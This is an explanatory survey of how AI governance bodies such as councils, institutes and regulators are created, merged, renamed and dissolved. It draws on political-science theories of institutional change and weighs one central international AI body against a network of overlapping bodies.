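# Institutional design for AI governance bodies: creating, merging and dissolving councils

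## What AI governance bodies are and how they can be changed

An AI governance body is a standing or temporary group with a mandate to advise on, oversee or regulate the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It may be called a council, panel, institute, agency or board, among other names. Governments run most of these bodies, international organisations run some, and a few are part of the companies that build AI systems. Nearly all are young, and their founders have already merged, renamed or closed several. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, fifteen months after its launch. Google closed an outside ethics council in 2019 little more than a week after announcing it. Designers of such bodies want to be able to change them when the technology or politics changes, but also want companies, governments and the public to be able to rely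 on them until then.

Turnover of this kind is common in public administration. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) states that the UN Secretariat serviced more than 240 intergovernmental committees and forums in 2025. Over the preceding decade, member states had set up more than 60 such bodies and discontinued more than 50. *How to abolish a public body* (Dalton, Amos and Gill, 2023) reports that two thirds of the UK's 2010 arm's-length bodies (public organisations that work at some distance from ministers) no longer existed by 2023, though some had only changed category.

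### Mandate, secretariat, legal basis and function

A body's mandate is the written statement of what it may and must do. UN documents use the word more narrowly, for a single request or directive to UN staff, so one UN office can work under many mandates. A body's secretariat is the paid staff who run its daily work, and they are often not the people named on its reports. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that established the UN's scientific panel on AI, 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years, while the Secretary-General finds support staff "within existing resources", meaning without new money. More than 15% of General Assembly resolutions in 2024 ordered new work without new money, and the UN calls this practice unsustainable.

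The legal basis is the instrument that creates the body: a treaty, resolution, statute, executive order, memorandum of understanding or company charter. It determines who can change the body later.

Bodies also differ in function. An advisory council gives opinions and someone else decides. A scientific assessment body, such as the UN panel, summarises research without prescribing policy. Standard-setting bodies write technical specifications, which companies follow voluntarily until a law or contract makes them compulsory. Testing bodies examine AI systems directly and need engineers, computing power and access to the models. Regulators make or apply binding rules, and those with enforcement powers can also investigate and punish breaches. One body may do several of these things. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) divides the field by role into coordinators, analysers, developers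 and investigators. The coordinator mainly keeps other people's efforts consistent.

Closing an advisory council causes less disruption than closing a regulator, which leaves firms with rules to obey but no body to answer to. British figures are consistent with this. The number of advisory bodies of the most common type fell from 500 in 2010 to just over 100 in 2022, and Dalton and colleagues attribute the fall to how easily ministers can abolish them or turn them into departmental committees.

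### The possible changes

Founders can get into trouble while they are still setting up a body. In the UK, Parliament must authorise a new body's spending before work begins. The National Audit Office's *Reorganising arm's length bodies* (2012) reports that the public auditor has qualified his opinion on the accounts of a number of new bodies that started work before getting this authorisation. In the US, the Federal Advisory Committee Act governs most committees through which outsiders advise the government. Such a committee cannot meet until it has filed a charter setting out its mission and duties (Stuessy and Marchsteiner, *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, 2024). A new body must also hire or borrow staff, start its own records and, if its legal basis allows, make its own agreements.

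Adding a unit to an existing body avoids most of that. The unit uses the host's staff, budget and filing system, and the host signs its contracts and is responsible for its legal duties. A US subcommittee that reports only to its parent committee falls outside the Act, though the agency must still approve it. The host can usually close the unit as easily as it added it.

Renaming a body does not in itself affect its staff, money, records or contracts, except that every document using the old name needs correcting. But a new name often comes with a new mandate, which changes the body's legal duties even if the staff stay where they are. Old agreements may no longer fit, and the body may not get extra money for the extra work.

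A body, or one of its functions, can also move to another host. The formal transfer can be very fast. In the UK, a transfer between ministers usually takes effect as soon as the government announces it to Parliament, according to The National Archives' *Machinery of Government and organisational change*. Relevant records should go with the function. If some stay behind, the old host holds them on the new host's behalf for freedom-of-information purposes. Staff may keep their old employment terms for a long time. Customs staff who joined the UK Border Agency, and moved to the interior ministry when the agency closed in 2013, still had different contracts from their colleagues a decade later.

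A split divides one body among several successors. In August 2020, for example, the health secretary decided to close Public Health England, which had itself combined the work of more than 70 bodies. Its work passed to the National Health Service, a new health security agency and a unit inside the health ministry. That unit took a year after the transfer to sort out its IT. The successors competed for the same public health specialists. One interviewee told Dalton and colleagues that senior managers spent about 20% of their working hours on the abolition during some of the worst months of the pandemic.

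A merger joins two or more bodies under one governing structure. In an absorption, one body keeps its own structure and takes in the other, as the UK's work and pensions department did with Jobcentre Plus, the agency that ran its job centres. Merging bodies have to negotiate common pay, whereas staff from an absorbed body mostly adapt to the host. The department saved money by cutting duplicate jobs and bringing Jobcentre Plus wages into line with its own. In either case, contracts and debts need a new owner, who may not expect them. Someone who helped close the bodies whose work passed to Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, recalled in a piece for the Institute for Government that liabilities had landed on "unwitting Departments".

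Some bodies become dormant, meaning that they still exist in law but do little or no work. Their legal duties remain in force and their records stay where they are. British ministers cannot dissolve a body with a royal charter by executive action, but they can withhold its grant and board appointments where they control both. *Dissolving a Public Body* (2006), by the Agencies and Public Bodies Team, says that the body "would effectively cease to exist" as a result. The US officially labels a statutory committee "administratively inactive" if it has no end date and no approved charter.

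A body can lapse without a decision if it has a sunset clause, which ends it on a set date unless someone renews it. The two-year charters of US advisory committees work roughly like this. A review clause requires someone to re-examine the body at a set time but does not end it. The UN panel has a weak review clause, under which the General Assembly "may" decide on the panel's continuation during a wider review of digital policy in the Assembly's eighty-second session. Even that is unusual, since more than 85% of active UN mandates carry no instructions on review or termination. Under the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), member states agreed to put review clauses in all new and renewed mandates and encouraged cycles of three to five years, but they promised clauses that end a mandate only "as appropriate".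 When a body does lapse, borrowed staff go back to their employers, unspent money generally returns to the funder, and the host keeps the files and any unfinished contracts.

Dissolution is the formal end of a body, whether or not its tasks pass to another. Staff transfer or lose their jobs, and someone has to take over the pensions. Leases may run past the closing date. The National Audit Office warns that debtors may not pay if they hear that an organisation is closing. Records go to a successor or an archive, and somebody must sign the last accounts. For these reasons, a body sometimes continues to exist for a while as a legal shell after handing over its functions. The Hearing Aid Council, a small British regulator, handed over its functions in March 2010 and formally ended four months later.

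### Who can make a change, and how fast

The table sets out the usual position. Speeds vary widely within each row, and the dated cases are single examples.

| Legal basis | Who creates the body | Who alters it | Who ends it | Rough speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States that negotiate and ratify it | The parties, under the treaty's amendment rules | The parties together; one state alone can usually only withdraw | Years |
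| UN resolution | Member states in the General Assembly or another UN organ | Member states, by a new decision | Member states, or an expiry date in the text | Months to a year or so; the UN AI panel waited eleven months between the decision in principle and its terms of reference |
| Statute | The legislature | The legislature, or ministers where a statute lets them | The legislature, or ministers where a statute lets them | Often years; about five to abolish the Hearing Aid Council |
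| Executive order | The president or other head of the executive | The current office-holder | The current office-holder; in the US, also an unrenewed charter | Days to sign, months to wind up |
| Memorandum of understanding | The ministries, agencies or companies that sign it | The signatories, by agreement | The signatories; often one can leave on notice | Weeks to months |
| Company charter | Founders or shareholders, with the board | The board, usually with a shareholder vote | The board and shareholders; the board alone if the body rests only on a board decision | Days to months |

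Legislators can make a statutory body easier to change or close by writing that power into law. The 2006 British guidance says that laws creating new bodies should normally include a power to wind them up later through secondary legislation, which ministers make and Parliament can reject. The UK government's *Using the Public Bodies Act 2011* explains that the Act listed existing statutory bodies that ministers could then abolish, merge or modify by order. In the US, by contrast, a president cannot end a statutory committee by executive order, and statutes required 58% of the 1,021 advisory committees in the 2023 fiscal year.

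Bodies that were not set up by statute can also be slow to close. Public Health England was not a statutory body, so abolishing it did not require a bill, but it closed six months after its first target date because dividing its functions among several successors was hard.

### Easy to change, easy to weaken

A body that is easy to change can keep up with a fast-moving technology, but it is also easy to weaken. A president can use executive power to set up an AI council in a week, and the next president can use the same power to close it in a day. A council created by statute is harder to close, but its mandate is also harder to update when it no longer fits. Abolishing the Hearing Aid Council took five years, which is a very long time in AI, given that ChatGPT was released less than five years before December 2026.

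*AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) compares four types of US institution as models for AI oversight and finds the same trade-off. Advisory committees and congressional subcommittees were quick to set up but tended not to last. Sentencing commissions, which have a varied membership and permanent research staff, built up authority over the years but took more political effort to create. The comparison relies on a few case studies and the researchers' own judgement, so it gives little idea of how strong the trade-off is.

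A body's legal basis also protects its existence better than its work. A minister who cannot dissolve a body may still be able to cut its budget or leave its seats empty. Before treating a body's survival as a credible commitment (a promise they can rely on because breaking it would be difficult or damaging), outsiders should look at who controls its money and appointments as well as at its founding document.

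Stix adds that because existing institutions are hard to change, building a new one may be quicker and cheaper than repairing an old one. That is plausible for any single case, but doing it often enough produces many bodies whose work somebody has to keep consistent.

Coordination cost is the time and money this takes. It also arises between the units of a single body, so it matters in every choice between one body and several. Separate bodies hold joint meetings and write parallel reports, and tasks can go undone because each body assumes the other is doing them. About half of the development mandates in the UN Secretariat's programme budget appear under more than one entity, though the United Nations adds that overlap can be useful when member states intend it. Splitting a body can turn an internal exchange into an external one or end it. When ministers broke up the Audit Commission, which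 oversaw the auditing of English local government, its value-for-money researchers moved to the National Audit Office and lost much of the local audit evidence they had used.

Merging governance bodies moves costs into the combined body. A 1993 US order told agencies to close a third of the committees they had set up at their own discretion. By 1997 the total number of committees had fallen by a third, but committees had more members on average and committee costs had risen. Congressional auditors suggested that mergers might be the reason. Whether one body or several costs less probably depends on how often the people doing the different jobs need to work together.

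### The available evidence

There is little direct evidence on AI governance bodies because they are few, most are only a few years old, and hardly anyone has evaluated one. Older public bodies have not been evaluated much more often. Dalton and colleagues found no requirement across the British government to write a business case before abolishing a body, and the National Audit Office judged central government weak at identifying and securing the benefits it hoped to gain from reorganising.

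Much of what we can say about AI bodies therefore comes from elsewhere. Theory explains why a promise is more credible when its maker cannot easily withdraw it, but does not quantify the effect. Design arguments address AI directly but rest mostly on analogy. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effects of merging or enlarging groups, though the tasks are far simpler than running a regulator. Statistics on the lifespans of public bodies cover many cases, but the causes are hard to separate. In studies of mergers, financial effects are easier to measure than quality. There are also histories of older global bodies, which most resemble an international AI institution, but there are few such bodies and each had its own politics. Even the detailed British work on abolition is based on six closures, which the researchers chose partly because they looked instructive, and on interviews with about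 25 people involved.

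## Theory of institutional change: flexibility against commitment

Political scientists have several theories of why governments create new institutions, alter old ones or leave them alone. Most come from research on treaties, trade organisations and national agencies rather than AI. The theories differ on how much founders can foresee and whom founders most want protection from, and therefore on how easy a body should be to change.

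### Rational design

Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, assume that states build institutions deliberately to serve their own goals. They describe each institution by five features:

- membership: who may join
- scope: which issues it deals with
- centralisation: how far a single entity does shared work, such as collecting information or settling disputes
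- control: how members take decisions, including voting weights and vetoes
- flexibility: how the rules cope with new circumstances

Flexibility can be limited or deep. An escape clause lets one member suspend an obligation in an emergency, such as a surge in steel imports, while the agreement stays unchanged for everyone else. A renegotiation or sunset clause reopens the whole arrangement.

Koremenos and colleagues expect more flexibility when states are unsure what an agreement will lead to, because it lets them gain the benefits of cooperation with less risk of getting stuck with a bad bargain. They also expect more flexibility when members disagree about who should gain most, because states bargain harder over terms they will have to live with for longer. They expect less flexibility as membership grows, since renegotiation becomes slower and gives more members the chance to hold out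 for a better deal. For example, commodity agreements among about forty countries come up for renegotiation much less often than monetary agreements among the G7.

*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) applies this reasoning to how long agreements last. Its model predicts that states will choose a fixed term more often when they are more uncertain and more averse to risk, and less often when a fixed term is more burdensome. These predictions held up well on a random sample of agreements. In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, for example, Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large export quotas, while many fast-growing African producers wanted room to expand. Because the agreement had a limited term, both sides could accept quotas that neither would have accepted permanently.

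This evidence shows what states choose, but not whether fixed-term agreements work better. According to *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements*, the laws and institutions already surrounding a negotiation, as well as uncertainty, strongly influence whether states set a time limit.

Flexibility seems to suit AI governance because governments know little about what the technology will do in five years, but the argument for planned renegotiation assumes that they will learn something in the meantime. Koremenos and colleagues note that renegotiation is less useful when there is more "noise", meaning other influences that hide an agreement's effects. If AI accidents fall after a new body starts work, governments may be unable to tell whether the body, better engineering or luck was responsible.

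Founders can also draw conflicting advice from the theory. Koremenos and colleagues expect states facing uncertainty to want more power to block decisions, such as a veto. A veto protects a cautious member but makes the body harder to change. Each conjecture covers one feature and holds the rest constant, and the researchers accept that features can work against each other.

They also assume that states value future cooperation enough to keep to an agreement, and they exclude crises in which immediate incentives outweigh everything else. This assumption might fail if a government believed that a few months' lead in AI would give it a lasting advantage, and then no choice of term or review date would help much.

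### Counting the links between bodies

Koremenos and colleagues also expect more centralisation as the number of participants grows, because one central organisation can replace many two-sided negotiations. A group of n bodies has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so eight bodies form 28 pairs and five form 10. Merging eight bodies into five therefore seems to remove 18 links, or almost two thirds of them. If the eight bodies stay separate and a central office coordinates them, they need only eight links.

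These figures overstate what a merger saves, because most pairs of bodies have little to discuss. A council on AI in schools, for example, rarely needs to talk to a laboratory that tests models for help with weapons. Suppose each of the eight bodies works regularly with only three others. Then there are 12 active links rather than 28. If six of the bodies merge in pairs, each with a regular partner, five bodies remain. Three of the links are now inside merged bodies, and the other nine still connect separate bodies.

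The three links that moved inside the merged body still carry coordination costs if the original teams keep doing different jobs. The teams now share a director and a filing system, which may lower these costs, but having fewer bodies does not lower them by itself. A merger saves more when two teams were doing the same job and one of them can stop.

A central office has limits too. If every pair of the eight bodies needed to talk, each body's link to the office would carry the business of seven pairs and the office would handle all 28, so a delay there would hold up everyone. States also worry that central agencies will waste money or extend their own authority, which Koremenos and colleagues give as one reason centralisation often stays low. The same worries arise in debates over centralising AI governance.

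### Use, select, change, create

Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, doubt that states plan as well as the rational design theory implies. They assume that decision-makers start from what they have, consider a few options in order, and stop at the first that is good enough. In standard game theory, by contrast, players look ahead to every possible outcome and reason backwards to the best first move.

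In this account, states try four options in a fixed order. They first use the obvious existing institution, as when a new virus goes to the World Health Organization. If several institutions could take the problem, states choose among them. For example, the countries that produce most patents moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization, which had better means of enforcement. If no existing institution fits, states change one, for instance by revising its founding treaty. They create a new institution only when these options fail, most often after a breakdown or major crisis such as the Second World War.

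Creating a new body comes last because it is the riskiest and most expensive option. Members of an existing body know roughly what it can do, while founders of a new one must agree on membership, money and powers without having seen it work, and may end up with something worse than they had. By the mid-nineteenth century, merchants in Egypt were calling for an international system to settle trade disputes. The "Mixed Courts" that met this demand opened only in 1876, after long negotiations among the leading trading nations, and lasted until 1949.

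Limited foresight can make agreement easier. Jupille and colleagues point out that states may bargain less hard when they cannot tell who will gain or lose. This gives founders of AI bodies a reason to act early, before governments and companies know which rules would favour them. But early founders also know less about what the body will need to do.

The many new AI councils and UN committees do not necessarily contradict the claim that creation is rare, because Jupille and colleagues reserve "creation" for a new institutional order. A committee that an existing organisation sets up under its own rules is closer to what they call "use". The sequence probably also predicts less about councils that rest on an executive order or a memorandum, because these are much quicker to set up than treaty bodies.

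The theory is also hard to test unless researchers can say beforehand what "good enough" means to the states involved. Otherwise they can explain any decision to keep or replace an institution by judging afterwards whether it was good enough.

### Founders who expect to lose power

Both theories mostly treat institutions as solutions to shared problems. Moe (2005), in *Power and Political Institutions*, objects that the winners of a political contest can impose a public agency on the losers, who cannot walk away as they could from a business deal. Moe (1989) had already argued that the winners design the agency to be hard to undo because they know their opponents may one day govern and control it.

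de Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, sets out the methods that Moe describes. Founders can write a detailed mandate that leaves the agency little choice, staff it with professionals who will defend their independence, limit political oversight, place it in a friendly part of government and give the courts a larger role. All of these methods have a price, since an agency that future opponents cannot redirect is also hard for its founders to redirect. Moe concludes that political uncertainty leads founders to accept structures they would never choose on technical grounds.

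Opponents of an agency also influence its design. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the 1989 work, they press for rights to appeal, present evidence and delay decisions, partly to stop the agency from working well. A clumsy agency may therefore result from a compromise between its supporters and people who wanted it to fail.

In the United States, a founding law protects an agency because new laws are hard to pass. As Moe notes, creating an agency may take a strong coalition, but a weaker or quite different one can later block its abolition. In a parliamentary system, however, a government with a secure majority can usually repeal its predecessor's law, so writing an agency into law protects it much less. The British government's power to abolish listed statutory bodies by order fits this argument.

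De Figueiredo tests Moe's logic with a repeated game in which two groups compete for power. In each period the winner puts its own programme in place and decides whether to overturn its rival's. A group receives 1 if only its own programme is running, 0 if only its rival's is, and β, a number between 0 and 1, if both are. Each group values a benefit in the next period at δ times the same benefit now. If either group ever overturns the other's programme, neither will spare the other's programme again.

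The group more likely to win does so with probability p in each period. Keeping the truce gives it β in every period, which is worth β/(1 − δ) in total. Breaking the truce gives it 1 now and 1 in each later period it wins, which is worth 1 + δp/(1 − δ). It therefore keeps the truce if β is at least 1 − δ(1 − p). If δ is 0.9 and p is 0.5, β must be at least 0.55. If p rises to 0.9, β must be at least 0.91, because the stronger group would lose little from retaliation.

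Close contests can make it easier for rivals to leave each other's agencies alone, the opposite of what Moe's argument would lead us to expect. The reason is that each side is regularly in opposition, rather than uncertainty about who will win. If the two groups took turns in office, a β of about 0.53 would be enough to sustain this restraint.

De Figueiredo then adds the option of insulating a programme (making it hard to undo). When one group usually wins, only the weaker group insulates. This fits two of Moe's own examples, the US agencies for environmental protection and consumer product safety, whose supporters had seldom held power and did not expect to hold it for long. Part of the disagreement is over what "uncertainty" means. De Figueiredo measures it by how close the contest is, and he accepts that Moe's claim holds if it means a low chance of winning.

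If this is right, the people most likely to want a rigid AI regulator are those who have a brief majority and do not expect another. Parties that expect to alternate in office need rigid rules less, provided both gain from continuity. The model leaves out much, including new parties and changes in what the groups want, and a fast-moving technology could easily cause both.

### Path dependence

A body can also become hard to remove without anyone designing it to be. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, explains this through increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes staying on it more attractive than switching. An organisation pays its large set-up costs only once. Its staff learn the job, other organisations adapt to it, and people make plans expecting it to continue.

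Pierson illustrates the idea with an urn that contains one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour, then repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles at a level that can be anywhere between none and all, and that depends most on the first few draws. Pierson argues that small or accidental events in politics can likewise have large effects if they come early, and that some courses become almost impossible to reverse.

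The Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson’s Path Dependence)* (2008) lists Pierson's reasons for thinking politics is especially prone to path dependence. Political results depend on many people acting together. Institutions are densely connected, so changing one affects others. People in authority can use it to increase their own power. Politics is also complex and opaque, which makes mistakes hard to recognise and correct.

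An AI testing institute could become entrenched if companies built their reporting systems around its forms, other countries copied its tests, and firms that had already paid to comply opposed abolition because it would help competitors that had not. Entrenchment would make the institute more dependable even if its legal basis were weak, but it could also keep a poor test in use long after a better one existed.

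Researchers use "path dependence" loosely, which makes the theory harder to assess. *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence* points out that some mean only that the past influences the future, while others mean that an institution is locked in and can hardly change. Increasing returns would explain lock-in, but a body's old age is not evidence of them, since it may have survived because it works well or because nobody has tried to close it. The theory also doesn't suggest that most young AI bodies are safe from closure yet, since others have had little time to adapt to many of them.

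### Change under an unchanged charter

Even a body that nobody can abolish may change a great deal. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2010) gives the example of the British House of Lords, which grew out of informal talks between the Crown and powerful landowners in the thirteenth century and survived into the democratic era.

They distinguish four types of gradual change. Which type is likely depends on how easily defenders of the old rules can block formal change and how much freedom people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules. The AI examples in the table are hypothetical.

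| Type | What happens | Example for an AI body | Most likely when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | A government replaces a council's voluntary code with binding rules | Blocking is hard and the rules leave little freedom |
| Layering | Founders add new rules beside the old ones | A council keeps its charter but gains a separate testing unit, which takes over most of the work | Blocking is easy and the rules leave little freedom |
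| Drift | The rules stay the same, but their effect changes with circumstances | A regulator covers only models above a fixed amount of training computation, and efficient new models fall below it | Blocking is easy and the rules leave much freedom |
| Conversion | People use the same rules for a new purpose | An institute that began by testing for accidents uses the same powers mainly for national security | Blocking is hard and the rules leave much freedom |

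Drift and conversion can leave the charter unchanged. In the drift example, the regulator keeps its name, staff and legal powers while covering fewer and fewer of the systems that matter. Its opponents only have to block updates and do not need to repeal anything. The veto points that protect an agency in Moe's account can therefore also make it obsolete. To tell whether a body still does its job, one has to look at which systems it covers and how it spends its time.

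The four types are better for describing change than for forecasting it. Real cases often combine them, as when founders add a new unit that gradually displaces an old one. The freedom a rule leaves is also hard to measure before somebody tries to use it.

### Renewal votes

Founders can guard against drift by requiring a body to be renewed regularly, but outsiders then have less reason to rely on it. Suppose a body has an 80% chance of surviving each renewal vote. If the votes are independent, its chance of surviving three is only about 51% (0.8³). To have a 90% chance of surviving all three, it would need a chance of about 96.5% at each vote.

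The interval between votes matters as much as the odds. With annual votes the even chance comes after three years, and with votes every five years it comes after fifteen. A skilled engineer with a secure job elsewhere might accept an offer from a body with five-year votes but turn down one from a body with annual votes. The body with annual votes would have to pay more, borrow staff for short periods or hire people who care less about security. Some of its staff would probably leave before each vote, when it most needs to show results.

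The same doubt affects companies. Suppose a compliance system costs a firm £2.5 million now and will save it £1 million in penalties and delays after each of the next three votes, provided the body still exists. If the body is certain to last, the firm saves £3 million and the system is worth buying. If the body has a 0.8 chance of surviving each vote, the expected saving is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about £1.95 million, and the firm does better to wait.

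Moe describes the same problem in two older settings. Legislators cannot guarantee that a future legislature will keep their promises, and the less credible a promise is, the less interest groups will offer for it. English kings in the seventeenth century had trouble borrowing because nobody could force them to repay. On one well-known account, they could raise more money after Parliament and independent courts limited their power. Moe adds that the kings fought these limits and gave way only after violence and revolution, so people may have to be forced into commitments that later prove useful.

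The figure of 0.8 is invented, and real votes are seldom independent. If a single election settles all three votes, the chance of surviving them all may be close to 0.8. If each renewal makes the body more established, as Pierson's theory suggests, its later chances improve. They could also get worse if firms delay investment and good staff leave, because the body will have achieved less by the next vote. A firm's investment may keep its value after the body closes if the rules remain in force and a successor applies them, since companies often care more about the rules than about who enforces them.

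### Planned adaptive regulation

Planned adaptive regulation can provide some flexibility without putting the body itself in doubt. Lawmakers decide in advance when and how a regulator will revise its rules, and have someone collect the evidence needed in the meantime. The body and the revision procedure stay fixed, while the technical rules can change. The US Clean Air Act works partly this way. It requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its national air-quality standards every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee.

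When the procedure for changing rules is set in advance, a firm knows when a rule may change, who will decide and what evidence will count, even if it does not know what the next rule will be. It can build its compliance system so that the parts most likely to change are easy to replace. Staff can expect to keep their jobs through a revision. An AI law, for example, might fix the duty to test powerful models and the regulator's right of access to them, and leave the list of tests to a yearly review.

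The Antarctic Treaty applied a similar idea. As Koremenos and colleagues describe it, the treaty has no end date, but its founders set one procedure for changing it in the first thirty years and another for afterwards. At first, the parties met regularly and could alter the treaty only by unanimous consent. After thirty years, when they had a better idea of its costs and benefits, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

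A schedule does not guarantee that reviews happen on time. The Environmental Protection Agency has often missed its five-year review deadline. Each review also gives lobbyists a fixed date to prepare for, and members of an international body can use it to hold out for a larger share of the benefits. Choosing the interval is especially hard for AI, because thirty years is far too long but a review after one year may come before anyone can tell whether the rules have worked.

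## The arguments for one AI body, many bodies or a modular system

Some people want a single international body for AI, while others prefer many bodies with overlapping mandates. Supporters of a modular design would give each function to a separate body and define the links between them, so that governments could replace one body without rebuilding the rest. Most of the arguments rest on analogies with trade, climate and nuclear governance, because nobody has tried all three arrangements on AI and compared them.

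### Six considerations from 2020

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) were the first to set out in full the question of how far a single global institution should coordinate, oversee or regulate AI. They draw six considerations from the history of other international arrangements, which range from world trade, highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), to environmental policy, spread over hundreds of agreements. Two considerations favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on how well founders design the central body.

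One argument for centralisation is that a central body can have more political power. Negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures because they feared a conflict with WTO rules, so the WTO influenced policy well outside trade. Without a central authority, contradictory policies can last for decades, as when the ozone treaties encouraged the use of gases that warm the climate. But the WTO example shows only that a central body can be powerful, and that power may have made the environmental treaties worse. Cihon and colleagues also accept that the WTO had American backing and that its influence may simply have come from American power.

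Efficiency and participation also favour a single body. Each environmental agreement has its own meetings, reports and secretariat, and poorer states and campaign groups struggle to keep up with them all. Separate AI bodies also compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven leading international AI initiatives, while a hundred other states were party to none. Cost explains only part of this gap, since some initiatives admit only selected states.

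One argument against centralisation is that centralised bodies can be slow and brittle. The Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26%. In the Uruguay Round of trade talks, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The trade comparison is limited evidence against centralisation, because both negotiations took place within the same trade system and the second also covered services and intellectual property. It shows that more members and a longer agenda slow talks down, which would be a problem for any body with global membership.

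Cihon and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean that a central body may fail to adapt or may fall under the influence of the companies it should control. The International Labour Organization struggled to reform itself in the 1990s, and critics said companies had undue influence over the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. A single body is also easier to lobby. But when there are many bodies, rich companies can afford to send people to every meeting, and their critics often cannot.

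The fourth consideration, breadth against depth, is the choice between many members and strict rules. It also counts against centralisation, because a central body needs both. Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate so that the US president could join without the Senate's approval, and the US later withdrew anyway. With several bodies, a reluctant power can join some and stay out of others.

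Forum shopping, which means choosing, leaving or creating a venue to get a better result, could help or harm. One example is the transfer of intellectual property rules to the WTO, which developing countries opposed. Another is the campaign against landmines, whose supporters left slow UN weapons talks and obtained a separate treaty banning the mines. A recognised forum already existed in both cases, which suggests that creating a central AI body would not stop determined states from going elsewhere. Most successful moves have been American-led, so the option is worth more to strong states than to weak ones.

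Policy coordination could also favor either a central body or separate ones. A central body can keep its own rules consistent, but separate bodies sometimes coordinate without one. For example, many trade agreements came together in the WTO, although this took decades.

Cihon and colleagues drew no overall verdict from these considerations. They thought a well-designed central body could be valuable, but warned that locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". In the meantime, they wanted someone to monitor whether AI bodies contradicted each other, took steps to work together and filled gaps unprompted. They suggested surveying practitioners, mapping which bodies cite each other and using software to look for contradictions in their documents.

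### The case for one body

In 2023, three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, called for an international authority over the most advanced AI. Their model was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. The authority would inspect AI systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea. The argument is that a dangerous system can harm people in any country, and that companies facing strict rules in one place can move to another. A body that covers only willing countries would therefore miss the most important cases.

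Chesterman once proposed an IAEA-style agency but now puts more weight on whether anyone with power would create one. He argues that major change requires a crisis, a stronger claim than that of Jupille and colleagues, who expect new institutions mostly after one. The IAEA, for example, followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. When UN members discussed AI at a summit in 2024, he writes, there was "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. A few private companies also hold power over AI because they decide what to build and when to release it. In the summit's agreement, states committed to following international human rights law in their digital legislation but only "called on" companies to respect it.

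Even the IAEA grew slowly. It opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on a leading role in non-proliferation after the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, and gained stronger inspection powers only in 1997. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima produced a much more unified response.

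Supporters of a central body can answer that political conditions change. Chesterman notes that by mid-2026, worries about cybersecurity had led the Trump administration to provide for government scrutiny of advanced models before release, though the scheme was voluntary and its tests were classified. States also control some things that AI companies need, as US export controls on advanced chips show. If governments suddenly want a central body, they might be able to use a design prepared in advance.

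This answer is partly convincing, but it makes the warning about lock-in more serious. Governments that create a body during a crisis will have little time to get its mandate right, and they may give it strong legal protection out of fear. If Chesterman is right about crises, founders of a central AI body should take particular care over how later governments can change it.

### Regime complexes and the case for many bodies

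A regime complex is a set of partly overlapping bodies that govern one subject, with no hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor introduced the term in 2004 to describe the governance of plant genetic resources. In *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011), Keohane and Victor applied it to global warming. They argued that a regime complex could have advantages over any politically feasible comprehensive system, because separate arrangements could adapt to the wide differences in what governments wanted and could do.

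The argument for having several institutions rests on what governments would actually agree to. Keohane (2010) said in a lecture that an ideal comprehensive system would be better, but that people should "make the best of a bad situation". Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) predicted that AI would get several institutions rather than a single one.

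Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, are more enthusiastic about having many bodies, which they consider the best fit for AI, and they think attempts to consolidate them are premature. Their main evidence on speed is how ideas spread from the G7. The G7 took up AI in 2016, and its work led to a set of principles in 2019 at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Forty-four countries adopted them, and the G20 drew on them. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI. By early 2025 about fifty governments outside the G7 supported the code, and the OECD had created a way for companies to report how they followed it. The G7 could move first because it is small and its members already agreed on a good deal, and larger groups could then adopt the result. This shows that voluntary texts can spread quickly,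 but not that they change how companies behave.

The second argument is that overlapping bodies provide insurance against each other's mistakes. Suppose three bodies test the same AI model and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is only 0.1% (0.1³). If all three run the same test on information from the same company, the chance may still be close to 10%. This insurance therefore requires some duplication, with several bodies doing the same job in different ways.

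Much of the duplication in AI governance does not seem to be of this useful kind. Kerry and colleagues cite a study that had found 200 sets of AI ethics principles by 2023. Another set provides little protection if nobody tests the models. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Geith, Lundgren and Tallberg, who coded more than a hundred AI governance institutions and found no hierarchy among them, a concentration in Europe and only weak differences in function.

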